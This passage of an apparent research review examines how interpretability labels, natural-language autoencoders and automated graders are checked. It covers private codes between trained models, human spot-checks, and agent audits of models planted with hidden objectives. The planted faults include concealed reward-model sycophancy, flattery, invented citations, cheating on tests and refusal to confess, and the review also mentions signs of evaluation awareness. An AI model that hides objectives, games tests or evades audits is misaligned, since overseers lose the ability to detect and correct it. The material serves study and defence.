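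In all five runs with standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed a private code, meaning false wording that the reconstructor relies on. In an invented example, the activation contains the fact that a stall sells apples, and the target hasn't yet read anything about payment. The verbalizer writes "the buyer pays in silver" for apples and "the buyer pays in gold" for pears. The reconstructor has learned this code, so changing "silver" to "gold" spoils the reconstruction, and the false claim counts as grounded. In one of the marketplace runs, a code did occupy a slot that the target had not yet read.

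The flip test measures only what the pair's own reconstructor relies on, so it can't show by itself that the code is private. Dingeto therefore repeated the test with an independent reconstructor that had never been trained on the pair's explanations. In the slots with codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23.

If the drop had occurred simply because the new reconstructor was worse at its job, true claims should have lost their grounding too, but they stayed grounded. As in the crossed design described earlier, the comparison cancels out a grader's general quality and leaves only its special relationship with one explainer. Unfamiliar phrasing doesn't explain the drop either, because the result was nearly the same when the independent reconstructor had learned from differently worded sentences in a different order.

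These verbalizers were first trained on correct descriptions, but joint training still led them to develop the codes and write false descriptions.

Dingeto's remedy changes the target's training, adding linear outputs that keep chosen facts readable in its activations. In the artificial scenes, new NLAs for these targets described the chosen facts almost perfectly and had no codes. On Pythia-160M, a real model, the share of stated words that were true rose from 0.06 to 0.44. The method covers only facts chosen in advance, and it can't help someone study a finished model because it has to be part of the target's training.

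The Pythia experiment also included a useful grader that isn't a language model, a linear probe that compares a claim with the activation. The probe doesn't take the explanation's prose as input, so it can't learn the code. Given one true and one false claim, it ranked the true one higher 82% of the time on the ordinary model and 96% on the specially trained one.

### Why paraphrasing can miss a private code

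Anthropic's paraphrase test and Dingeto's codes concern different ways of hiding information, which resolves the apparent conflict between them. A paraphrase changes the form of an explanation but keeps its meaning, even if that meaning is false. "The buyer pays in silver" might become "the customer hands over silver coins", and the trained reconstructor would still recover the apples. A French translation would probably work too, since a language model represents "silver" and its French equivalent similarly. Anthropic's result is therefore good evidence against codes that use word order or punctuation, but little evidence against codes made of false statements.

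The evidence from Claude doesn't show that its NLAs use such codes, either. Deleting false claims related to the topic hurt reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones, so the false claims carry some information. But they can do this without a private code, since the name of a Korean chronicle would suggest Korean history to any informed reader. The released Qwen NLA also seems to rely mostly on gist. On Pythia-160M without the special training, however, 48% of the stated words were grounded and only 6% were true, which is the pattern a code would produce.

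Replacing a Claude NLA's reconstructor with an independently trained one would test this directly. If the false claims convey only gist, the new reconstructor should use them about as well as the original. If they are a code shared only by the verbalizer and the original reconstructor, their grounding should drop sharply while that of the true claims persists. Training another reconstructor is expensive at this scale, but cheaper than training a second NLA because the verbalizer is reused.

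### Copies as readers and copies as checkers

A copy of the target model already associates activations with words the way the target does. This helps it find the right words for an activation, but also makes it a weak checker, because the same associations can help a second copy recover the activation from wrong words. Li, Guo and colleagues compared a self-explainer's predictions with the target's actual behavior, so these associations could raise the score only by making the predictions more accurate. An NLA rewards agreement between two copies, so the associations can raise the score without making the explanation more accurate.

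Using a reconstructor from another company makes the check more independent, and so does using one that was left out of the joint training. The codes came from training two models together, and a reconstructor that had not taken part exposed them. A fresh copy of the target could also do this, and it could still read the target's format. But it would not catch a habit the target had before that training. If the target already used "gerund" for every word ending in "-ing", every copy would too, and the false wording would look grounded to the new reconstructor as well.

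This matters most for claims that nobody can check against a text. In some safety tests, NLA explanations suggested that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, although it never said so. When Anthropic varied how realistic the prompts were, the share of transcripts with such explanations mostly changed in the expected direction. Šekrst and Geld reply that the activation might represent only that a prompt looks artificial. A verbalizer copied from Opus could recognise the same artificial features and describe them as suspicion, and an independent copy would probably accept the description. Anthropic answers that the verbalizer receives a single activation, not the whole conversation, so it has less opportunity to draw its own conclusions.

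One detail in Anthropic's data supports the sceptics a little. The method flagged two of 50 ordinary, non-test coding sessions as showing awareness of being tested. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the explanations apparently reflected that topic rather than a belief by the model that it was being tested.

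## Human checks of labels and graders

A human check may catch mistakes that a second model would repeat, because people don't go through the training that language models share. How much it catches depends on the question people answer. If they just repeat the grader's task, the check only shows whether the grader interprets labels as people do. To find out whether the labels are true, researchers have to compare people's answers with what the target model did.

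### Contractors, volunteers and GPT-4

For the 2023 study of GPT-2 neurons, OpenAI hired contractors to write labels and evaluate them. Bills and colleagues found that GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people did. GPT-4 was also worse than people at simulating neurons. Atkinson and Feucht report that larger models did this better than smaller ones but had not reached human performance. People preferred the labels with higher simulation scores.

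That preference is some evidence that the score ranks labels sensibly, but a person can prefer the better of two wrong labels. Even the study's highest-scoring labels were often wrong in Huang and colleagues' phrase test.

Human labels don't always score best. Atkinson and Feucht describe a method called SASC, in which a helper model writes a label and then writes new text to fit it. The score is how far this text raises the activation above its average on ordinary text. With GPT-3 as the helper, its labels for parts of BERT, an older language model, scored higher than human ones. The score used BERT's real activations, but GPT-3 wrote the test text and may have interpreted its own labels more accurately than human ones. The human labels may also have been worse.

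Some volunteers who competed with GPT to write labels on Neuronpedia left comments about the scoring. One complained of "GPT's incorrect answer, which scores more points", and another thought the top-scoring label was "accurate by overgeneralizing". A third thought somebody else's label was better than their own, which had scored highest. These few comments can't show how often the scoring favors a worse label, but overgeneralizing, the fault described in the second, is one that tests on random texts tend to miss.

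### Whether graders read labels as people do

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) had people repeat a grader's task without knowing its answers. The task involved labels for parts of mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote a label for the tokens that each expert receives. The grader, GPT-5.6 Luna, then read the label and a text with some tokens highlighted, and judged whether any highlighted token fit the label.

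Human raters did the same for 150 texts, six for each of 25 experts in one layer of gpt-oss-20b, with two people judging each text. The two people agreed on 80.7% of the texts, and a person and the model agreed on 85.7%. Some of this agreement is due to chance, which Cohen's kappa removes:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.49 between people and 0.60 between people and the model. The first kappa implies chance agreement of about 62%, which two raters would reach if each gave the more common answer three-quarters of the time. With only 150 texts, the difference between the kappas could easily be noise.

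This is useful evidence that the grader understood the labels much as people did, unlike the loose use of "gerunds" in the earlier example. But the labels still predicted the real routing poorly on the same layer, with an F1 of only about 0.46.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the grader that searches NLA explanations for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected a test. Two of them graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%. It was hard to separate explanations that refer to a test from those that only describe a task's format. The agreement concerns only whether an explanation mentions a test, and the explanation itself could still be a confabulation.

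A 3% disagreement rate can also matter more than it seems, because the method flags a whole transcript if any of 50 sampled explanations mentions a test. If the grader wrongly flagged 1% of explanations, independently, it would flag 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39%, of transcripts in which no explanation mentioned a test. Its false-positive rate per explanation must be much lower on ordinary coding sessions, where the method flagged only two of 50 sessions, but 186 explanations are too few to establish that.

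*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* includes a harder reading task. For 100 features, three graduate students did the same task as GPT-4o mini, choosing which of three sets of generated text matched a label. The explainer had written the label from the feature's direction without access to this text, so the text was fresh evidence. The paper's alternative annotator test compares how well the model and each person agree with the remaining people. The model "wins" against a person if its agreement is no more than a set margin lower, here 0.15. GPT-4o mini won against all three students (p = 0.03).

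With that margin, a judge could win while being somewhat worse than a person. But the paper reports that GPT-4o mini outperformed the students, and suggests that people struggle to notice subtle changes across many texts. Replacing the model with a person could therefore make checks of this kind of evidence worse.

### A thousand labels for $720

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) used human graders in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* and compared their answers with the neurons' real activations. They tested five labelling methods on 100 neurons from each of two image models, giving 1,000 neuron-label pairs. Online workers saw a label with 15 images at a time and selected the images that showed the labelled concept. For each pair, two workers judged each of 90 images. At $0.06 for every 15 images, the 180,000 judgments cost $720.

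Earlier crowd studies showed people a neuron's top-activating images and asked how well the label fit them. This measures only recall, so a label that is too broad can still score well, as with the "pets" neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues instead estimated the correlation between the crowd workers' answers and the neuron's activations over the whole dataset.

Having three workers check every image would have cost about $600 per pair. The sampling therefore favoured the most informative images, mainly those that strongly activated the neuron and that SigLIP, the image-and-text model, rated as likely to contain the concept. Each answer was then weighted to correct for its image's chance of selection. This cut the number of images needed by a factor of about 30.

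The workers were wrong about 13% of the time, which is a serious problem for rare concepts. Suppose a concept appears in 1% of images and two workers both say that it is present in one. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that they are right is

(0.87² × 0.01) / (0.87² × 0.01 + 0.13² × 0.99) ≈ 0.31

Two human votes are still more likely to be wrong than right. One remedy, replacing the fixed 1% with SigLIP's estimate for each image, improved accuracy but made a model part of the human check. The table shows the average correlations for ResNet-50, one of the two image models.

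| Labelling method | SigLIP alone | People, fixed 1% | People plus SigLIP's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.241 | 0.178 | 0.211 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.150 | 0.182 |
| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.126 | 0.164 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.153 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| MAIA | 0.140 | 0.122 | 0.131 |

Linear Explanations, Oikarinen and Weng's 2024 method, used SigLIP to write its labels. The method ranked first even when people supplied all the answers, so SigLIP's bias toward its own labels doesn't explain the win. Its lead over the next method was 0.05 with SigLIP as the grader and 0.02 with people, though noise in people's answers would shrink any lead.

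Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that the ranking of the methods was stable and that SigLIP is a reliable grader. On the second image model, people and SigLIP ranked the methods identically. On ResNet-50, Describe-and-Dissect, which uses a language model to write labels, ranked fourth when SigLIP graded and second when people did. Its lead over CLIP-Dissect was within the margin of error, so the evidence of a bias is weak.

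### Sorting 16,384 features with three experts

Kim and colleagues designed DECODE to find out why labels fail. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each label 16,384 features from one layer of Gemma 2 9B. Llama then scores each label on fuzzing and detection. A small embedding model gives a third score, which measures how much closer the label is in meaning to texts that activate the feature than to texts that don't.

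The system also measures how far the three explainers agree. It splits the labels into phrases and groups phrases with similar meanings. Each explainer has a total weight of 1, which its phrases share equally. If a group contains phrases from E explainers with a combined weight of W, the consensus score is

S = (1/3) × the sum over groups of W(E − 1)/2

Suppose Llama writes "mathematics", Gemini writes "mathematical terms", and GPT writes "maths vocabulary" and "textbook style". The first three phrases form one group with a weight of 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5, which counts in full because all three explainers contribute to it. "Textbook style" counts as 0 because no other explainer gave a similar phrase. S is therefore 2.5/3, or 0.83.

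If three explainers all wrote "negation" for the feature that responds only to "not" after a modal verb, their agreement score would be 1. Kim and colleagues warn that agreement among explainers "may reflect shared biases", so they include the interpretability scores as a second source of evidence. But Llama, one of the explainers, also supplies two of the three interpretability scores.

Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours sorting features with the system. They gave a final category to 88, 85 and 106 features by hand, and a classifier trained on each expert's decisions sorted the rest.

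| Category | Meaning | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | The labels fit the examples | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Noisy activation | The examples have no coherent pattern | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| Missed syntax | The labels omit a surface pattern, such as a prefix | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed context | The labels omit a topic or tone | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 57 | 18 | 42 |

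The experts broadly agreed that noisy features were the main problem. If so, better explainers could fix only a small share of the failures. The experts' counts for missed syntax differed by a factor of 17, so the counts for the smaller categories are unreliable.

To judge the experts' accuracy, one of the paper's authors made a reference set from the 233 features that at least one expert had sorted by hand. Claude Opus 4.8 also sorted them, and the author consulted its reasons before deciding, so a language model had some influence on the reference answers. Rules based only on scores classified 58% of the noisy features as well-explained. The cut-off was an average score of 0.35, which is lenient because guessing would score about 0.5. A stricter cut-off might have caught more noisy features.

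The experts' hand-sorting had an average F1 across categories of 0.60 to 0.65, compared with 0.23 to 0.29 for the classifiers' decisions. Combining all three experts gave 0.62. That figure is based only on features that someone had inspected, so it doesn't measure accuracy on the other 16,151. The reference set over-represents ambiguous features, which probably makes the classifiers look worse than they are overall.

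In one failure, a feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. The labels for both features were accurate, and the first expert saw that the division was arbitrary only after reading the two sets of examples side by side.

### What a clean spot-check allows

Suppose someone picks 100 of DECODE's 16,384 features at random, about as many as people usually inspect, checks one label for each, and finds no errors. If a share p of the labels is bad, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Setting it to 5% gives the largest share that the check leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

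p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

If 100 checks find no bad labels, up to about 3% of the labels could still be bad, or about 490 of the 16,384. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of checks, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 checks that find no bad labels.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every bad label. If the reviewer misses half of them, the upper limit after 100 checks with no errors found doubles to about 6%, or nearly 1,000 labels. The calculation also assumes a random sample. The DECODE experts' features were not a random sample, because the system chose typical examples first and then ambiguous ones.

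### Correcting the grader's pass rate

A human sample can also be used to correct a grader that has scored every label. Let g be the share of labels that are good, s the share of good labels that the grader passes, and f the share of bad ones that it passes. Its overall pass rate P is

P = sg + f(1 − g), and therefore g = (P − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the grader passes 80% of all labels, and people find by checking that it passes 95% of good labels and 40% of bad ones. Then the share of labels that are good is g = (0.80 − 0.40)/(0.95 − 0.40), or about 73%. For 16,384 labels, the numbers are as follows.

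| | Good | Bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 11,320 | 1,787 | 13,107 |
| Rejected | 596 | 2,681 | 3,277 |
| Total | 11,916 | 4,468 | 16,384 |

About 14% of the passed labels are bad. The correction doesn't identify them, but users can judge from it how much to trust a passed label.

The size of the human-checked sample limits the precision of the corrected figure. If people estimated s from 100 good labels and f from 100 bad ones, the 95% range for g would be about 65% to 80%. The uncertainty grows quickly as s and f get closer together, because the grader's verdict then gives little information about whether a label is good.

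Errors that people share with the grader are a worse problem. Suppose that reviewers approve half of the bad labels the grader passes. They would estimate that it passes only 25% of bad labels, and the formula would return 78% instead of 73%. That 78% is the share of labels the reviewers would approve themselves, so the correction can't remove a mistake that people also make.

### Where to spend the checks

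When people can check only some of the labels, they should mainly check those that the grader accepts with confidence. Users will probably rewrite or discard a rejected label, and a borderline score is a warning, but a wrong label accepted with confidence reaches users without any warning. Shared mistakes are also likely to be among the confidently accepted labels. For example, Kohli's nine judges were sometimes unanimous and wrong.

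Many labelling tools instead send people the uncertain cases, because those teach a classifier more. DECODE does this for much of its procedure. Later, it asks for a human check when its main classifier is confident but two others disagree with it. If all three agree, the case may go unchecked, even though all three learned from the same few human decisions. The first expert suggested also checking a random sample of the confident cases, which would fill this gap.

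When reviewers check a larger share of some groups than others, the overall error estimate has to weight each group's error rate by the group's size, as in the image study. Suppose reviewers check 150 of 10,000 confidently accepted labels and find six bad ones, then check 50 of the other 6,384 and find 20. The estimated error rates are 4% and 40%, which implies about 2,950 bad labels, or 18% of the total. Without weights, the estimate would be 26 bad labels in 200 checks, or only 13%.

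### What human readers miss

People who receive the same examples as the explainer can make the same mistake, such as labelling a feature "legal contracts" when it responds to dates. The third DECODE expert wanted to type in new text and see whether it activated the feature, which would settle questions that a fixed set of examples can't.

A second study in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* had six graduate students rate how well three kinds of labels described 100 features of Gemma 2 2B. When judging how well labels described what activates a feature, the students rated those written from top-activating text above those written from the feature's output. The paper warns that the labels written from top-activating text may have had an unfair advantage, because the students compared them with the same data the explainer had used to write them.

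Reading a fluent label first can also steer a person's judgment. The second DECODE expert read the explainers' shared phrases before the examples. For one feature the phrase was "missing", and the expert searched for that idea, found few matches and rejected the labels. The expert then looked more closely, found expressions such as "citation omitted", and reversed the decision. The same expert made two more reversals of this kind, while the two experts who studied the examples first made none. In the "missing" case, reading the label first led the expert to reject a good label, but it could as easily lead someone to accept a bad one. Showing the examples before the label takes almost no extra effort.

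People also have biases. The third expert found surface patterns easier to overlook than patterns of meaning, and the explainer and grader might both have a similar tendency to identify topics before formats. Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that crowd workers may also favour simple labels over accurate ones that need specialist knowledge.

Some features may have no good short description in ordinary language. Atkinson and Feucht quote a suggestion from Huang and colleagues that explanations might be better written in a programming language, since natural language leaves so much open to interpretation. A computer could then test the explanation on any amount of new text without a human or a model interpreting it. This would work well for the "sta" feature, but it is hard to see how to write a short program for a feature that responds to sarcasm.

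## Stacked automation and audits with planted faults

People can check labels one at a time, but researchers often use labels as the first step in a longer process. A second model groups features with similar labels. An agent, which is a language model that repeatedly chooses and runs experiments and decides what to do next, uses the groups to explain how part of the network works. Another model then judges the agent's report. Each later step can correct earlier mistakes or build on them.

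### How a wrong label travels

Take the earlier feature that is active on "not" only after a modal verb, and suppose it still has the label "negation".

1. A grouping model puts it with features for "never" and "no", because their labels are similar.
2. An agent that studies how the target reads film reviews finds the feature active on "should not be missed". It concludes that the group forms a circuit that detects negation and reverses the sentiment.
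3. The agent's report describes this as the target's general way of handling negation.
4. A judge compares the report with the labels, finds that they agree, and passes it.

By the last step, the conclusion rests on the wrong label. Running the target on "did not" and checking its activations would expose the mistake at any point, but a step that uses only descriptions cannot do this.

### Three stages at 90%

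Suppose a chain has three stages, each right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three stages are right in 73% of chains (0.9³). If the stages always err together, all three are right in 90% of chains. With five stages, the figure for independent errors drops to 59%, but with shared errors it stays at 90%. By this measure, using the same model throughout looks like the better choice.

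The drawback is that when stages make the same error, there is no disagreement that might help someone notice it. The table shows 1,000 three-stage chains. The middle row assumes that the stages share one outcome, right or wrong, in 40% of chains and err independently in the rest, which gives each pair an error correlation of 0.4.

| Errors | All stages right | Stages conflict | All stages wrong |
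|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 729 | 270 | 1 |
| Correlation 0.4 | 797 | 162 | 41 |
| Identical | 900 | 0 | 100 |

If researchers investigate and repair every conflict, independent errors leave one faulty chain, while identical errors leave 100. If nobody investigates, identical errors do less damage than independent ones. The case for mixing models therefore depends on someone following up the disagreements.

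The arithmetic also assumes that each stage has its own evidence. A grouping model that receives only the mistaken label "negation" will inherit the error, no matter which company built the model.

### An agent that seemed to match the experts

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built a chain of this kind to explain circuits, sets of components that together carry out one task. Most of the components were attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. GPT-2 small uses the best-known of these circuits to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Experts had sorted that circuit's heads into groups such as "name movers", which copy the right name to the end of the sentence.

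The six test cases came from published papers. For each one, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 received the circuit's components and 20 prompts. It could check which tokens a head attends to, see which words an intermediate activation favours, and replace a component's output with its value from another prompt. It used these tools about 14 times per component. Claude then grouped the components by their descriptions, without further experiments, and GPT-5 matched each explanation to one of the experts' descriptions.

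The agent looked competitive with the experts, though it rarely matched them completely. But a simpler system, in which Claude received a fixed set of results and answered once, did about as well. Either the agent's own experiments added little, or the test didn't reward them.

Haklay and colleagues then asked Claude what it knew about the circuit for the Mary and John sentence, without letting it run anything. Claude listed the heads by layer and number and gave their functions. GPT-5 also recalled the published findings. Claude had shown no sign of this knowledge in its ordinary work, where it never mentioned recognising the task, mostly avoided the published terms and made some mistakes.

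The explainer and the judge came from different companies, but both had learned the same published answer. If the experts had misdescribed a head, Claude could have repeated the mistake and GPT-5 could have marked it correct.

To test how much Claude relied on memory, the researchers mixed its experimental results with shuffled ones. Accuracy dropped substantially once the shuffled share exceeded 70%, so memory alone doesn't explain the performance. Accuracy barely changed below that level, perhaps because Claude fell back on memory or because it recognised the real pattern through the noise.

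Informed guessing is another problem. In a task about which box holds which object, Claude could propose an algorithm close to the published one without running any experiments. Sometimes there are also few possible answers. One circuit has only two expert groups, so a judge that matched explanations at random would be right half the time.

Some expert answers were also doubtful. The literature describes one head in Pythia-160M as a "previous-token head", but on 150 ordinary texts the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that reported this accurately could lose marks.

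### Swapping parts of the network

Haklay and colleagues propose a test of the grouping that needs neither experts nor a judge. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the target's predictions. The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is

d(h₁, h₂) = ½(√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much the target's next-token probabilities change after a swap. The KQ swap exchanges the weights that determine where a head attends, and the OV swap exchanges those that determine what it passes on.

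A standard measure called the silhouette score then rates the grouping. If a is a head's average distance to the rest of its group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group, the head's score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.3, s is 0.33. A negative score means the head behaves more like another group than its own.

On the five circuits tested, random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, and the experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent's averages ranged from −0.13 to 0.07 and fell between the random and expert scores on every circuit. On every circuit except Pythia-160M's, groupings with higher scores also tended to agree more with the experts' groupings.

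This score comes from the target's behaviour, so two models that misread the same description can't raise it. But it also doesn't depend on how the agent describes the heads. If the agent grouped the name movers correctly but described them as "heads that find verbs", the score would be the same. The swap test can therefore catch errors in the grouping, but a wrong description can still reach the report.

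### Circuits with known programs

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) avoided relying on doubtful expert answers by using 84 small networks that implement known programs. One network computes the running fraction of tokens that are "x". The researchers excluded the Mary and John task because agents might remember it. Their agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes what it does and tests the proposal by intervening on the network.

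GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the agent's answers with the known ones, and only the lower of their two scores counted.

| Model running the agent | Quality of component descriptions | Accuracy on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Three of the models did better on the whole task than on its components, although the first column gives partial credit and the second doesn't, so errors didn't simply accumulate along this chain. This is probably because the final stage also received examples of the network's inputs and outputs and was told to trust them over the component descriptions. A late stage with its own evidence can recover from earlier mistakes, but it can also produce a correct summary when the component descriptions are wrong, which is a problem for anyone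 who wants to know how the network works.

Two graduate students graded a sample of the answers without knowing which model had produced them. The table gives Cohen's kappa.

| Subject of the judgment | Between the two people | Between people and model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Component description | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Whole task | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Soundness of the agent's test plan | 0.46 | 0.48 |

People and models often disagreed about whether a planned experiment would test the hypothesis. The people disagreed with each other just as much, so the problem isn't specific to model judges. But the judges were least reliable at assessing these plans, and unsound plans were one of the main reasons the agents failed.

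A correct final answer doesn't show that the agent tested anything. On 31 of the circuits, the researchers also ran Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed steps. It intervened on the network in only 15 cases, and in four it guessed the task from the examples without loading the network. Its accuracy on the whole task still matched HyVE's, at 0.767.

Khan and colleagues also publish each judge's scores separately, which gives a small version of the crossed design described earlier. On the whole task, the GPT judge gave the GPT agent 0.73 and the Gemini agent 0.85. The Gemini judge gave them 0.67 and 0.90. The interaction is

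(0.73 − 0.67) − (0.85 − 0.90) = 0.11

This would mean an average same-family bonus of about 0.055, but this estimate is based on a net difference of only about nine verdicts, and the interaction for component descriptions was −0.03. The data are compatible with no bonus. Taking the lower of the two scores is still a sensible precaution, because it prevents one lenient judge from raising the result.

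Gemini had led on the small networks, but Claude did better on a real model, Llama 3 8B. For a ten-component circuit that adds three numbers, human raters found eight of Claude's descriptions correct and only one of Gemini's. Gemini often mistook signals that only accompany the right answer for signals that cause it.

A judge at the end of a research chain may also have to decide which ideas are worth pursuing, which no known program can determine. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), models chose between two AI safety research proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. The margin of error is about ten points, so the model's result is barely distinguishable from guessing.

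### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

An audit with a planted fault tests a whole chain at once. Researchers train a model to misbehave and to hide it, then see whether an investigator who doesn't know the fault can find it. In the best-known case, Marks and colleagues gave such a model to four human teams in 2025, and three found its hidden objective (summarised in *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

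Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated this audit with agents. The target was a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, which rate a model's answers during training. The variant first learned from documents about an invented Oxford study listing 52 biases that all reward models supposedly have, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases and conceal why. An agent succeeded if its report established that the target had learned that its habits matched documented reward-model errors.

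According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with NLAs found the objective in 12% to 15% of runs without access to the training data. Agents without NLAs found it in less than 3% of runs, even with other interpretability tools. NLAs helped, but agents using them still failed in most runs.

The details suggest where they missed it.

- NLAs helped agents connect a habit to reward models, but didn't significantly increase the number of habits they found.
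- An NLA trained on a later layer often mentioned individual biases but never reward models. An auditor who happened to choose that layer would have missed the common cause.
- SAEs had a similar gap, with features for single habits and none for the objective behind them.
- When agents could search the pretraining documents, they found the invented study almost immediately, and NLAs gave no further benefit. Agents that could also search the later training data did worse, because they mostly looked there.

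Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. Two of the researchers marked 22 reports by hand and adjusted Opus's instructions until its grades agreed with theirs, so that agreement isn't an independent check. They also added a rule that credits evidence from the model's internals, which seems fair but helps reports based on NLAs more than others.

A comparison with a harmless model would be very informative. Researchers could give the same agents a version of Haiku that favors chocolate recipes but was never trained on text about reward-model biases, then count how often the NLA explanations still attribute its behavior to reward models.

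### Fifty-six faulty models

AuditBench covers more kinds of fault. Its 14 hidden behaviours include flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each one in Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, through example conversations or through documents that describe the behaviour. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, making 56 models in all.

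Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation. An investigation counted as a success if a language-model classifier matched any of the ten guesses to the planted behaviour. This criterion is generous, because in a real audit nobody would know which guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
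|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text continuations, from many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Simulated user messages, from many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Forced openings to the target's replies, from many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries from a separate automated audit | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools had a second model write a varied set of prompts and collected the target's responses, without using the target's internals. Tools that read or changed the internals raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by more than three points on models with the stronger training against confession.

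The SAE tool combines several automated steps. It takes the 50 strongest features on each token, and a language model judges whether their labels share a theme. If they don't, the tool discards the token before the investigator receives anything. This removes a lot of noise, but it could also remove a real warning if a few wrong labels make related features look unrelated. Labels that are all wrong in the same way would pass the check easily.

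In some runs the investigator agent received the relevant evidence but missed or misread it. One planted behaviour was cheating on impossible programming problems by writing code that fits only the test cases. The SAE tool returned features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became steadily more excitable during a conversation. The audit summaries described this directly, but the agent called it sycophancy.

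A misleading tool could also send an investigation in the wrong direction. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated those faults. Agents that read the audit summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them, and half of those runs tested ideas taken from the summaries. Even with its own access to the target, the investigator adopted an earlier stage's mistake.

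Access to the internals did help on a few behaviours. For document-trained models that were sceptical of AI regulation, the agent's success rose from one run in 16 to eight with SAEs and 14 with another tool, the activation oracle.

### Readers that inherit the fault

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations, and researchers often start from a copy of the target model. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment in which Fornasiere and colleagues planted a fixation on Italian food in one model and a fixation on military submarines in another, then trained an oracle from each. Each oracle tended to miss the fixation planted in the model it was trained from but caught the other one. The same pattern appeared with 20 models that each kept a secret word.

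This is the most direct evidence that a reader can share a target's fault and therefore fail to report it. But Anthropic's NLA, which also started from the faulty Haiku, sometimes named the invented study. It is unclear whether the method or the kind of fault explains the difference.

A reader made from the model before the fault was added can do better. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, applied the released NLAs, unchanged, to 12 finetuned models that concealed a word. The right word appeared in the explanations at 14% to 27% of token positions. On identical text, the word a model concealed appeared in its explanations at 12% to 25% of positions and another model's word at no more than 2.8%, so the text alone can't account for the result.

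In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from the finetuned model's and had the NLA describe the difference. This recovered the secret word for most of their models. It worked less well on models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training, for example on bad medical advice. On those models, it beat a method that used only the models' outputs but did not beat the best existing methods for comparing two models.

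Both approaches need an earlier version of the model without the fault. If the fault develops during pretraining, there may be no earlier version that is both free of it and capable enough to use.

### Looking in the right place

An audit can also fail because nobody generates the relevant explanation, even though the method could have produced it. Torrielli and colleagues generated 4.7 million NLA explanations, covering every position in transcripts from four datasets. DeepSeek V4 Flash judged whether each explanation was about the threat under study, such as an attempt to hijack the model's instructions. On three of the datasets, it classified only 1.3% to 30% of the explanations as being about the threat.

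At the lowest rate, 1.3% of explanations are relevant, so an auditor who reads the explanations at eight random positions has a 10% chance (1 − 0.987⁸) of reading at least one relevant explanation. At the highest rate, the chance is 94%. A simple ranking based on the structure of the conversation did much better than random selection. On three of the datasets, explaining only the top 5% of positions was nearly as successful as explaining every position.

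Training an NLA for longer doesn't necessarily make it more useful for auditing. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, built small audits with known answers for Qwen3 8B. In one, Qwen gave a wrong answer to a question that included a misleading hint, and a judge had to tell from the NLA explanation whether the hint had caused the mistake. The researchers knew whether it had because they had removed the hint and asked again.

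Scores on every test improved during the first 100 of 500 training steps. After that, scores on the hint test stayed flat, and the explanations became worse at revealing when a book was written or how Qwen had solved a maths problem. Reconstruction improved throughout training, so it can't indicate when the NLA is best at finding faults.

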